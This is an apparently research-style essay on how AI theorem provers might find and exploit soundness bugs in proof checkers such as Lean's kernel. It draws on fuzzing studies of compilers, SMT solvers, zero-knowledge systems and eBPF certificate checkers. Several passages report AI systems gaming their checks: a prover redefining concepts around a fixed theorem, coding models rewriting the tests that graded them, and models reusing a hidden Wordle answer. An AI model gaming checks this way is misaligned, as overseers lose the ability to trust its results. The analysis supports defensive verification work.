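Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the size and depth of human-written and machine-searched proof terms, or of the kernel features they use. The evidence on size is rough. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an exported copy of the Riemann proof takes up more than 61.5 billion bytes. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post, who links to a largely AI-written Lean library, says that in their experience AI authorship affects the size of the code much more than the subject does. This is one person's impression, and long source code need not produce strange terms.

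Sutherland's run of Lean4Lean comes closer to measuring how strange the proofs are. The program accepted all 175,187 modules, but five of them, or about 3 in 100,000, exceeded its limit on computation steps until he raised it. Some of Claude's proofs were therefore mildly strange, in that they required an unusual amount of work from a checker. The figure would mean more alongside an equivalent one for Mathlib.

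The rule of three also applies to the machine-written proofs. If none of the 175,187 modules hit a trigger set, the upper limit on their rate is about 1.7 per 100,000 modules, nearly as low as Mathlib's. This is evidence about AI-written proofs, and it will grow as more such projects pass. But the modules all come from one project, in which one mathematician directed one AI system towards a theorem that, as far as anyone can tell, is true. The figure would not carry over to a prover that spent a month on a false statement, or to one that had learned which odd terms the checker accepts.

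How much comfort to take from the resemblance depends on the small share of proofs that don't resemble human ones. Suppose 99% of a prover's output follows the human distribution exactly and the other 1% is strange, and let q be the chance that a strange proof hits the trigger set. Then:

p_S = 0.99 × p_H + 0.01 × q

Suppose p_H is one in a billion and q is one in ten thousand. The first term is then negligible, and p_S is about one in a million, a thousand times p_H. Someone who read a hundred of the prover's proofs would find about 99 that a human could have written, and would probably conclude that the proofs were safe inputs for the checker.

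A one-in-a-million chance of triggering a checker bug is small for a single proof. But when a prover makes millions of attempts and keeps the ones that pass, the unusual 1% of attempts matter far more than the rest.

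## How search makes a rare fault likely to be found

A person who submits one proof is very unlikely to hit a fault that one proof in a million would trigger. A search process submits proofs in bulk and usually also uses the results, for example by building on near misses or training on proofs that passed. It may also read the checker's source code to decide what to try next. All of this makes it more likely to submit a proof that triggers the fault.

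### Many attempts

The last section gave the chance that n independent attempts all miss a trigger set as (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the fault, the chance of triggering it at least once is about 1% after 10,000 attempts, 63% after a million, and 99.995% after 10 million.

AI provers already work on roughly this scale. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) compares its prover with earlier ones, including a system that had 16,384 attempts at each problem. At that rate, 100 problems would take 1.6 million attempts and give an 81% chance of a hit. If the agents behind Anthropic's Fermat proof made one attempt at each of its 29,511 theorems, the chance of a hit would be 3%. With a hundred attempts per theorem, it would be 95%.

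Real attempts are not independent. A hundred attempts by one model at one theorem tend to look alike, so if the first misses, the others probably will too. A fuzzer that makes each input by altering the previous one has the same problem. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) treats the inputs as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the one before. Such a fuzzer can spend a long time on harmless inputs, in which case the formula overstates the chance of a hit.

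Few people publish how often a repeated search succeeds, but Sean Heelan (2025) did so for an ordinary security bug in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had found a flaw in Linux's file-sharing code by hand. He then gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, told it what type of bug to look for, and ran the same query 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false alarms (the three figures add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

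o3 found the flaw in 8% of runs, so someone who had tried it once or twice would probably have concluded that it couldn't. At that rate, ten runs give a 57% chance of success and 36 runs give 95%. Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is the rate Sonnet 3.7 achieved.

Heelan then tried a harder version with about 12,000 lines of code. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100, but another run found a similar, real flaw that Heelan had not known about. He puts the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50, and he had to read the reports to tell which were true.

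Someone searching for a soundness bug can avoid most of that work by setting False as the theorem to prove, submitting every candidate, and looking only at what the checker accepts. As Heelan points out, it doesn't matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense when you can filter it.

### Building on near misses

The formula assumes that a failed attempt teaches the search nothing. Coverage-guided fuzzing does better by keeping inputs that got further into the program than earlier ones. AFL++, a popular open-source fuzzer, works roughly like this, according to its developers' *Afl Fuzz Approach* and *Technical Details*:

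1. Compile the target program with a little extra code at every branch point, so that each run records which jumps it made from one block of code to another. These jumps are called edges.
2. Put some starting inputs in a queue.
3. Take the next input and trim it as far as possible without changing how the program behaves.
4. Make many altered copies by flipping bits, adding small numbers, deleting or inserting chunks, or splicing files together. Run the program on each copy.
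5. Add a copy to the queue if its run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, or took a known edge a very different number of times. Discard the rest.
6. Go back to step 3 with the longer queue.

For example, if one run visits blocks A, B, C, D and E in that order, a later run that visits A, B, C, A and E counts as new because no earlier run had jumped from C to A or from A to E.

Suppose a bug needs an input that meets four separate conditions, and a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting any one of them. Blind sampling must meet all four at once. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) explains that the chance of following a whole path through a program comes from the chances of its branches. Here that gives 1 in 10¹². A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that meets one condition, alters it until it meets a second, and so on.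 If it always worked on the right input, it would need about 4,000 tries.

AFL can't tell which input in its queue is the right one to mutate, and the queue typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries. Picking at random from 10,000 entries raises the total to about 40 million tries, which is still 25,000 times fewer than blind sampling needs.

AFL's developer compared blind fuzzing with the full method on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes to a file. Starting from a dummy text file that reached 163 edges, blind fuzzing reached 265 and produced the first four bytes of a valid list of changes. The full method reached 2,597 edges in a comparable number of runs and built a list with four sections. The gap was smaller when both methods started from a valid list: blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and the full method 2,040, though only the full method found a crash. The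 test covered only one program, and AFL++ now labels the document reporting it as rather outdated. The second comparison is probably closer to the situation of AI provers, which are trained on many valid proofs before they start searching.

Coverage helps a fuzzer find a bug only if inputs that nearly trigger it run different branches from inputs that don't come close. The kernel that gets exactly one product wrong may run the same branches for that product as for any other. Coverage then can't show which inputs are closer to the bug, so the fuzzer has to sample blindly.

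AI provers can use the checker's verdicts in a similar way. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes a system that proposes intermediate steps and has a prover write several complete proofs based on each one. It returns more often to steps that led to more compiling proofs or that a language model rated highly. Using Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as the prover, with 32 attempts per problem, the system solved 26 of the 659 university competition problems in PutnamBench. The same prover solved 18 when it made its 32 attempts separately. But the system judges the proofs only by whether they compile, so a step that leads to a working exploit would also attract more attempts.

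### Training on what passes

Developers of AI provers often train the next version of a prover on the proofs that the checker accepted. Suppose that a prover uses an exploit in one attempt per million, that the exploit always passes, and that other attempts pass 1% of the time. The odds of an exploit are then 100 times higher among accepted proofs than among all attempts. If each new version's attempts resemble the accepted proofs it was trained on, exploits make up about 1 in 10,000 attempts after one round of training, 1 in 100 after two, half after three, and 99% after four. Exploits already make up half of the accepted proofs after two rounds, when they are only 1% of attempts.

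Each round multiplies the odds by one divided by the pass rate of genuine proofs. If genuine proofs passed half the time, the odds would only double each round, and the exploit would need 20 rounds to reach even odds. Training therefore spreads exploits fastest on problems the prover can hardly solve. *Kevin* (2025) reports this pattern in training a model to write code for graphics processors. Small models often cheated by copying the reference solution, and the paper suggests that the cheating programs were probably the only ones earning any reward. The developers switched to a more capable starting model but still had to tighten the checks.

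Selection can't favour an exploit until it has occurred at least once. If it occurs in one in a million attempts, a first round of 10,000 attempts would miss it 99% of the time. Details of the training also matter. For part of its training data, the LongCat team kept only one accepted solution per problem, which stops an exploit from dominating the data on problems that the prover can also solve properly. On problems that only the exploit can solve, it would still supply the one example. The team also favoured shorter solutions, which could favour an exploit because a proof that starts from a proof of False can be very short.

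The same team measured selection at work during its reinforcement learning stage. Around step 80 the pass rate suddenly shot up. The checks at that point required the code to compile and the target theorem to be unchanged, but the prover could edit everything around the theorem. It had learned, among other things, to redefine concepts that the theorem relied on. None of the tricks needed a kernel bug. The team added a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. It then had both versions attempt the same 1,024 problems:

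| Proofs that passed | Without the stricter check in training (step 100) | With it (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and unchanged theorem | 999 | 702 |
| The stricter check as well | 286 | 499 |

About 70% of the proofs that passed the original checks were fake by the stricter standard. The first version also produced far fewer valid proofs than the second, presumably because it had come to rely on the tricks even for problems it could have solved without them.

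Growth is not always this steady. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that could overwrite the tests that graded them. For about ten training steps they tried this and mostly failed, because their own programs didn't pass the tests they had written. They went back to solving the problems, then from about step 25 began rewriting tests again, this time successfully. A kernel exploit that needs several things to be right at once might well follow the same course, in which case a drop in suspicious proofs early in training would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

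Researchers disagree about how much checker errors matter in training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts work in which training tolerated a checker that was wrong up to 20% of the time with work in which training amplified cheating that began as a trace of contamination. In its own experiment, a small model learned single-digit multiplication from a faulty checker. The model cheated more when the same error was rewarded across more questions, and this effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. If this carries over to provers, random checker mistakes may do little harm, but a soundness bug isn't random. A proof of False can be used to prove any theorem, so what the prover learns from using it on one theorem applies to all the others.

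*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes one remedy: check a sample of accepted answers by a better method and use the results to correct the training. The paper derives conditions under which this reduces cheating and improves correctness, and confirms the effect in a simple simulated task. For a kernel bug, the better method could be a separately written checker.

An agent with a memory can repeat an exploit without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. Two of the models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover the solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

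### Reading the source

Besides testing the checker from the outside, an AI agent can read its source code, which is public for both Lean and Rocq, and look for places where the code relies on something that isn't guaranteed.

In Heelan's flaw, the Linux code released a piece of memory on the assumption that the next function would replace it or that nothing would use it afterwards. To see that the assumption was false, o3 had to work out how to get a connection into the right state, find a path on which the next function did not replace the memory, and find other code that still used it. A reader of the code can start from the assumption and work backwards to an input, whereas a fuzzer would have to hit on inputs that met all these conditions by chance.

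o3's report on the second flaw also made Heelan realise that his own proposed repair for the first one was inadequate. When he went back to o3's earlier reports, he found that some had made the same mistake and others had avoided it.

Heelan suggests treating language models like fuzzers, which sample from a distribution, so the repetition formula still applies but with a much larger p. If an agent found a given soundness bug in 1% of its readings of a kernel, 300 readings would give a 95% chance of finding it. A search that hit the same bug with one proof in a million would need 3 million proofs for the same chance. The 1% is only an illustration, based on a single success in 100 runs on a type of memory error that Heelan had told o3 to look for, and soundness bugs may be harder to spot. The rate could also be higher, since o3 dates from 2025 and Lean's kernel is shorter than the 12,000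 lines it was reading.

Reading the source code also works where coverage gives no guidance. If a kernel gets only one product wrong, testing other products gives no sign of getting closer to it, but the multiplication code may contain a special case that shows which product it is.

### What an accepted proof is worth

Suppose a search attempts a million hard theorems and genuinely proves 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If it also finds an exploit for 1 theorem in 10,000, it produces 100 exploits, and about 98% of the accepted proofs are genuine. If it finds an exploit for 1 theorem in 100, it produces 10,000 exploits, and only about 33% of the accepted proofs are genuine. On easy theorems, where the search succeeds half the time, about 98% would be genuine even with an exploit rate of 1 in 100. People who test a prover on easy problems may therefore see almost nothing wrong.

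These exploit rates are per target, so they rise with the number of attempts. If one attempt in a million is an exploit, 100 attempts per target give a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 attempts give 1 in 100. The larger budget alone could reduce the share of accepted proofs that are genuine from 98% to 33%, unless the extra attempts also found more genuine proofs.

Vamshi and Yang's results with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller version of the prover that used `apply?`, look a lot like this. They asked Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled, which revealed the ones with hidden gaps:

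| Search on PutnamBench's 659 problems | Accepted | Genuine | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate attempts per problem | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 128 separate attempts per problem | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 32 attempts per problem, guided by verdicts | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| 128 attempts per problem, guided by verdicts | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With separate attempts, quadrupling the budget added one genuine proof and four exploits. Guided search found more of both, and the share that were genuine stayed between 55% and 60%. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the additional exploits to the guidance, and they are right to be careful, given single runs and small counts. They found no successful exploits on a benchmark of easier competition problems, where the same prover solved around 80%.

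Listing the axioms exposed these exploits because Lean had recorded the gap each one left. If a proof exploited a kernel bug, its list could contain only the three standard axioms, and it would pass the same audit. Anyone who receives a proof that passes the audit therefore has to judge it partly by how likely the search was to find a genuine one.

No accepted proof of a false statement can be genuine, so developers could test for exploits by mixing statements they know to be false in with the real targets and seeing whether the checker accepts a proof of any of them. If the prover failed on all of 10,000 such statements, the rule of three would put its exploit rate below 3 in 10,000 targets. This would be a bound on the search itself, whereas Mathlib's clean record gives a bound only for human users. It would hold only for that version of the prover and that budget, and only if the prover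 kept trying to prove the false statements. LongCat's prover, for instance, can declare a statement unprovable and give up.

### Could the chance be exactly zero?

All these calculations assume that p is positive. If p is zero, a million attempts are no more likely to trigger a fault than one, and selection has no exploit to amplify. Someone could argue that p is zero for AI provers that write proofs with standard tactics, because the tactics build the terms, people have used them for years, and perhaps none of the terms they can build lies in any trigger set.

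Some evidence suggests that provers rarely find exploits. Vamshi and Yang audited two provers other than DeepSeek's on four benchmarks and found no exploits. Even DeepSeek's prover, when given physics problems, produced the suspicious pattern on only one of 200 problems in one benchmark, and none of the attempts containing it compiled.

Yet the exploit in their table used a standard tactic, `apply?`, and the bug behind it remained in Lean until version 4.20.0, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). The tactic `native_decide` is also easy to use, although Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) warns users to be careful with it. Provers use it for trivial things. One sample output from LongCat's prover calls it to confirm that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24.

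The argument does hold under strict conditions. A filter must reject anything outside a fixed list of tactics, because a language model normally gives every possible next word a nonzero probability. The listed tactics must be unable to build a term in the trigger set, whatever their arguments. The search must also be unable to add definitions or commands. For example, a bug might need a peculiar user-defined data type. A prover that can only fill in the proof of a fixed statement, with tactics that never declare new types, cannot trigger that bug unless the statement or library already contains such a type. LongCat's original checks would not have guaranteed this, because they let the prover write anything around the theorem.

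The condition on arguments is the hardest to meet. Any tactic that does arithmetic will pass the prover's numbers to the kernel. If the kernel gets one product of two 20-digit numbers wrong, a prover choosing 20-digit numbers at random would hit it about once in 10⁴⁰ tries, so a blind search would almost certainly never find it. An agent that had found the two numbers by reading the kernel's code could trigger the bug on its first attempt with a standard tactic.

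## What fuzzing found in compilers, solvers and verifiers

A tester who feeds a program millions of generated inputs can easily notice crashes, but wrong answers are harder to spot because the tester usually doesn't know the right ones. Compiler testers found ways around this problem, and others have since applied the same ideas to tools much closer to proof checkers.

### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into machine code. Its most harmful bugs are miscompilations, in which the translation seems to succeed but the resulting program does the wrong thing. If a random program prints 4172, you can't tell from that number alone whether the compiler compiled it correctly.

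In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr presented Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the tester can find bugs without working out the correct output by hand.

Two correct C compilers can disagree about a program, because C leaves the meaning of some programs undefined. A program that reads past the end of an array, for example, may do anything. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026) explains that Csmith generates only valid programs whose behaviour the language defines. A disagreement about one of these programs therefore points to a faulty compiler. Comparing compilers still misses any mistake that they all make in the same way.

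Csmith found bugs in mainstream C compilers, but its results on CompCert, the verified C compiler, bear more directly on proof checkers. Of CompCert's 42,000 lines, Donaldson (2026) counts about 6,000 for the compiler itself, 4,000 for definitions of what programs in each language mean, and 32,000 for the proof that the compiler preserves that meaning. The proof did not cover the whole compiler, and according to Kiran Gopinathan's blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the Csmith team found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

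Le, Afshari and Su introduced a different method in 2014, which they called equivalence modulo inputs. It needs only one compiler. Take this function:

```
int f(int x) {
  int y = 2 * x;
  if (x > 100) y = y - 7;
  return y;
}
```

When x = 5, the function returns 10 and never subtracts 7, so a tester can delete the third line, compile the new version and call it with 5 again. The two versions are different functions, but they must agree on this input. If the new version returns anything except 10, the compiler got one of them wrong.

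Deleting a line that never ran on the test input can still change how the compiler optimises the program. The compiled code must work for any input, so the compiler has to account for the line when it determines which optimisations are safe. The tester can also make many variants of a real program, so the test programs need not be as odd as purely random ones.

### Solvers and program verifiers

An SMT solver takes a logical formula and decides whether any values of its variables make it true. Many program verifiers depend on such solvers, and if a solver wrongly reports that no such values exist, the verifier may approve a faulty program.

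Researchers had already asked language models to write test formulas, but about half of the formulas were invalid, and calling the model repeatedly took a lot of computation. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead has GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation once and write small programs that generate valid pieces of formulas. The fuzzer then takes an existing formula, cuts out some parts, fills the gaps with generated pieces and sends the result to two solvers, Z3 and cvc5.

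If one solver reports that the formula can be true and the other reports that it can't, one of them has a soundness bug. To find out which, the fuzzer evaluates the formula with the values the first solver found. If the formula is true for those values, the second solver was wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested solvers on about ten million formulas, and 727 of the formulas, or roughly 7 in 100,000, triggered a bug. After removing duplicates, they reported 45 bugs, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Most were crashes, six were cases where a solver gave values that did not satisfy the formula, and four were soundness bugs, three of them in Z3.

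Most of the bugs affected only the solvers' development versions, so they were probably recent, but three bugs in Z3 were more than six years old. One bug in cvc5 appeared only when the formula contained a quantifier over a variable that the rest of the formula never used. A person would have little reason to write such a quantifier because it is almost irrelevant logically, but it changed the path that the solver took.

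Nauta and colleagues tested VerCors, which checks programs against specifications written into the code. They looked only for crashes, which can be recognized without knowing the right answer, so they could not detect unsound results. Their tool, AValAnCHE, can use several kinds of generator. Coverage-guided changes to raw text found nothing in VerCors, because the parser rejected most of the inputs. Generators that followed the input language's grammar did better.

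They list 29 issues. VerCors crashed on an empty list of named constants and on a function whose name ended in 2147483648, and it could not parse C++ names made up only of the letters u and l. They say that code review and ordinary tests would have been unlikely to catch several of these. The errors were shallow and the crashing inputs short, so even a simple input can fall outside what the developers had considered.

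The same approach found three bugs, two of them new, in another verifier, VeriFast. It found none in Dafny, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that earlier testing of Dafny may be the reason. Donaldson notes that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds generally depends as much on how reliable the program already is as on how clever the fuzzer is. The bug counts in these studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking tools.

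### Cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly

A zero-knowledge proof system lets a prover run a program and convince a verifier that the output is correct, without the verifier rerunning the program. The system turns the program into constraints, which are equations that the values in a correct run must satisfy, and the verifier checks a short cryptographic proof that the constraints hold.

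If a proof system leaves out a constraint, a dishonest prover can get a false result accepted. Honest users never notice, because a correct run satisfies the missing constraint anyway. A proof assistant's kernel can have the same kind of bug if it omits a check that every term from the front end would pass.

Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *ARGUZZ*, tested six systems that produce such proofs for ordinary programs, usually written in Rust. Their fuzzer works as follows:

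1. Generate a random calculation and rewrite it into equivalent forms. For example, the remainder of a divided by b + c becomes the remainder of a divided by (c + 0) + b.
2. Combine the versions into one program that returns "success" if they all agree and "failure" if they don't. The right answer is now known in advance.
3. Run the program normally. A crash or a "failure" reveals a bug.
4. Run it again, but change one instruction partway through, as a dishonest prover might. If the program now returns "failure" and the verifier still accepts the proof, the system has a soundness bug.

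The fuzzer found eleven bugs in three of the systems. Step 3 found eight incompleteness bugs, which make a system reject valid runs. Step 4 found all three soundness bugs. In the most serious one, the RISC Zero verifier accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0. The bug was a missing check that affected every instruction that reads two registers and writes to a third, and earlier security audits had not caught it. RISC Zero's developers paid a $50,000 bounty and fixed it. Developers have fixed all but one of the other bugs.

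Some of the same researchers then built a fuzzer for languages designed specifically for zero-knowledge proofs, described in *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026). The fuzzer runs a program on two inputs that give different outputs. It then takes the record of the first run and replaces the output and some of the intermediate values with those from the second. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so the combined record can't describe a real run and the system must reject it.

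One bug was in the language Noir. The test program multiplied a fixed point on an elliptic curve by its input, then checked a flag that marks the "point at infinity". Input 1 should give 42 and input 0 should give 123. The fuzzer combined the input and point from the run on input 1 with the flag and output from the run on input 0, so input 1 appeared to give 123. Noir accepted this because its constraints determined the point's coordinates but did not connect them to the flag.

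Mixing values carelessly usually breaks some other constraint, and the system then rejects the record for a reason unrelated to the bug. The fuzzer therefore keeps the two runs identical up to one chosen place and tries several ways of mixing the values after it.

It found 13 bugs in four toolchains, seven of which affected soundness. Watzinger and colleagues measured how hard the repaired bugs were to find again, using ten separate campaigns per bug, each on one processor core for up to a week. For the five that the fuzzer had first exposed when a system accepted an invalid run, the results were:

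| Bug | Campaigns that found it | Median time | Median number of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noir: large constraints translated wrongly | 10 of 10 | 1 hour 21 minutes | 3,865 |
| gnark: missing constraints in curve multiplication | 10 of 10 | 4 hours 9 minutes | 3,857 |
| Noir: flag not tied to the point | 9 of 10 | 3 days 1 hour | 123,584 |
| Corset: missing constraints after return statements | 1 of 10 | 6 days 12 hours | 273,132 |
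| Circom: reversed sign in a translation step | 0 of 10 | – | – |

The medians cover only the successful campaigns. All five are soundness bugs, but some needed far more search than others. A tester who ran one week-long campaign and missed the Corset bug would have learned very little about whether it existed. All ten campaigns missed a separate Noir crash that required the exact number 2¹²⁸ inside a particular kind of expression.

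Watzinger and colleagues also ran an older fuzzer, which checks only valid runs, on the same software with the same time limit. It exposed none of the soundness failures that the invalid runs had revealed, because it tests whether valid runs behave consistently, not whether the system rejects invalid ones. Ordinary use of a proof assistant is much more like the older fuzzer's test, since people mostly submit valid proofs.

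### A proof checker inside Linux

The closest parallel to a proof assistant's kernel is the eBPF analyser in Linux. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, but the analyser must first confirm that each one is safe. It is cautious and rejects many safe programs. For example, it can reject a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, the second starting where the first ends and using at most the space that remains. The analyser tracks the second record's start and length separately. Each could be as much as 800, so it calculates that the program might write as far as byte 1600.

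The research project BCF lets the user overcome such an objection by supplying a proof, called a certificate. In the example, the certificate has 33 steps and shows that the start plus the largest allowed length is always exactly 800. As in proof-carrying code, an outside program finds the proof and a checker inside Linux checks its steps. The checker, including its table of rules, is about 5,500 lines of C.

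In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) wrote a replacement for this checker and proved in Lean that it accepts only valid certificates. In the process, they found 13 bugs in the original, seven of which let a false statement through. The original did not check two kinds of proof step and accepted whatever equation the certificate stated. It also had a rule for comparing products that was correct for whole numbers but not for a computer's fixed-width numbers, which wrap around when they get too large. For example, 64 × 2 is −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic.

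Cai and colleagues wrote a 13-step certificate that used the multiplication error to "prove" that whatever problem the analyser reported could never occur. The same version of Linux accepted forged certificates when running BCF's checker and rejected them when running Keel.

Cai and colleagues found two of the bugs when they tried and failed to prove that a rule was sound. An audit that compared the original code with Keel's specification found six more, fuzzing found two, and both methods found the remaining three. AI tools carried out the audit, so its results are also evidence of what an AI system can find by reading a checker's source code. The researchers confirmed each bug themselves, by a failed proof, by a certificate or fuzzer input that triggered it, or by reading the code.

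The fuzzer altered existing certificates and ran both the original checker and Keel on each altered version. It used the certificate format to replace whole steps or terms, and coverage of the original checker's code to guide the search. If the original accepted a step that Keel rejected, either the original had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's rules, and a person read the step to decide which.

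Four half-hour fuzzing campaigns tested about 64 million certificates. Cai and colleagues credit fuzzing with three of the seven bugs that let false statements through. Only fuzzing found one of them, in which the checker treated joining two strings of bits as if the order didn't matter. Failed proofs had already revealed the other two when fuzzing found them again. The fuzzing used only about eight hours of processor time, either for each checker or for both together, so a longer search might have found more.

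Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of the 64 million inputs. This matters partly because the fuzzing tested the compiled program directly. Keel's Lean proofs, which include tens of thousands of lines written with the help of AI tools, are only as reliable as Lean's kernel and the assumptions about how C behaves.

### Verified software and what surrounds it

Gopinathan's own experiment, in April 2026, tested lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib written by ten AI agents. The agents had proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte always gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had it attack the program with AFL++ and other tools. Some of these tools monitor a program's memory use and report any access outside the space it has reserved,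 so they can detect such errors without knowing the correct output.

After about 106 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested an enormous array, the calculation of its size wrapped around to a small number, and the program could then write far beyond the memory allocated to it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote. The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. It tried to allocate memory for the file size stated in an archive's header without checking that size, and ran out of memory.

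*To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* compares this with CompCert, where the bugs were also in the unverified part. The comparison is fair, but the proofs may not be the only reason for the clean result. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even if nothing has been proved about that program. The unverified archive reader's own code didn't corrupt memory either. Gopinathan does not claim that the runtime bug makes Lean's kernel accept false theorems.

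The results of the recent studies are as follows:

| Study and target | Inputs | Bugs | Soundness bugs | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: Z3 and cvc5 | About 10 million formulas | 45 | 4 | 40 |
| Nauta and colleagues: VerCors | Generated programs, open-ended | 29 | Not tested | At least 9 |
| Hochrainer and colleagues: six zero-knowledge systems | Generated programs, open-ended | 11 | 3 | 10 |
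| Watzinger and colleagues: four zero-knowledge toolchains | Generated programs, open-ended | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| Cai and colleagues: BCF's proof checker | About 64 million certificates, plus an audit and proofs | 13 | 7 | Keel avoids all 13 |
| To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!: lean-zip | About 106 million runs | 2 | 0 | One repair pending in April 2026 |

### Do these bugs affect ordinary users?

Developers may reasonably ask whether anyone will ever encounter a bug that a fuzzer found. *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?* (Marcozzi et al., 2019) examined how much the miscompilation bugs found by fuzzers affect real software, and found that the effect was small.

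This is unsurprising, because a miscompilation does harm only when three conditions hold. The user's program must contain code that triggers the bug, the bug must change the machine code in a way that can alter the program's behaviour, and someone must run the affected instructions with values that give a wrong result. A bug can easily fail to meet one of these conditions in every program that people have written.

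There is also a selection effect, because users of a mature compiler have already run into the bugs that ordinary code often triggers, and developers have fixed them. The bugs left for a fuzzer to find are mostly those that ordinary code seldom reaches.

The small effect supports the claim that people's proofs and machine-searched proofs can expose very different bugs. Fuzzers find many real bugs that ordinary code rarely triggers. In the earlier notation, p_S is much larger than p_H for these bugs. If fuzzer-found bugs regularly broke ordinary programs, fuzzers would only be finding sooner what users were about to find, and a long clean record among users would be good evidence that a fuzzer would find little.

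Cai and colleagues loaded 1,588 program files from real projects into Linux, once with BCF's original checker and once with Keel. Both versions accepted the same 1,226 files and rejected the other 362. The original checker had seven bugs that let false statements through, but none changed the verdict on any file.

Each full round of loading involved 276,604 certificates. If none of them wrongly changed a verdict, the rule of three would put the chance of an ordinary certificate doing so below about 1.1 in 100,000. Mathlib's clean record gives almost the same limit for human-written Lean proofs. Yet several of these bugs would each let someone who knew about it forge a certificate that worked every time.

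Ordinary certificates also reached the faulty code. In a subset of 361 files, 7.2% of proof steps were of kinds that the original checker never checked. Those steps did no harm because the program that wrote the certificates filled them with true equations. Heavy use of code is therefore poor evidence that it rejects bad inputs if it has received only good ones.

The same findings give ordinary users less reason to worry. A mathematician who writes a proof with familiar tactics has little reason to doubt it after someone discovers a soundness bug that needs a bizarre term, and much the same is true of someone compiling their own code. Neither should take much comfort from this when the input comes from someone else, or from a search process that gains by finding the flaw. Marcozzi and colleagues found a small effect in software that people wrote to do a job, not in software chosen for its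 ability to break the compiler.

### How far the comparison with kernels goes

Mainstream compilers have millions of lines of code, while Lean's kernel has about 8,000. A kernel also doesn't need most of what makes compilers complicated, such as dozens of interacting optimisations. Fuzzers should therefore find far fewer bugs in a kernel than in a C compiler.

BCF's checker is a better comparison because it is only somewhat smaller than Lean's kernel. It had about one bug that let a false statement through for every 800 lines. At that rate, Lean's kernel would have about ten. That estimate is probably too high, because BCF is a recent research project whose developers had left some steps unchecked, whereas Lean's kernel has been used and examined for years. But BCF shows that a few thousand lines can contain several such bugs, even in code written to reject bad proofs.

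The kinds of mistake may carry over better than the figures. Three of the faults described above involved numbers too large for the space available: the comparison of products in BCF's checker, a second BCF rule that dropped the high digits of a constant, and the array size in Lean's runtime. Lean 4's kernel has its own fast code for big-number arithmetic. A checker that did all its arithmetic by slow, simple rules would have fewer places for such a mistake.

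A kernel is harder to fuzz than a compiler in one respect, because random terms almost never have a valid type and the kernel rejects them early, much as VerCors's parser rejected raw text. The successful fuzzers stayed close to valid inputs by altering real certificates, refilling real formulas or splicing together real runs. Most of what AI provers write is close to valid without special engineering, because they have learned from valid proofs.

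Wrong results are easier to recognize in a kernel than in a compiler or solver. A compiler tester needs a second compiler or a carefully altered program to notice a wrong result, and a solver tester has to work out which solver is wrong. If a kernel accepts a proof of False that uses no extra axioms, the tester knows the kernel is unsound.

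## Game glitches and reward hacking

Video games and physics simulators also contain bugs that ordinary users rarely encounter, and researchers sometimes discover one when a program they are training starts to score far too well. Scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of all of them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a simple kind of search from the 1970s, which repeats three steps:

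1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add random noise to the 1.7 million parameters of each copy.
2. Play one game with each copy.
3. Move the network's parameters towards a weighted average of the 50 copies with the highest scores.

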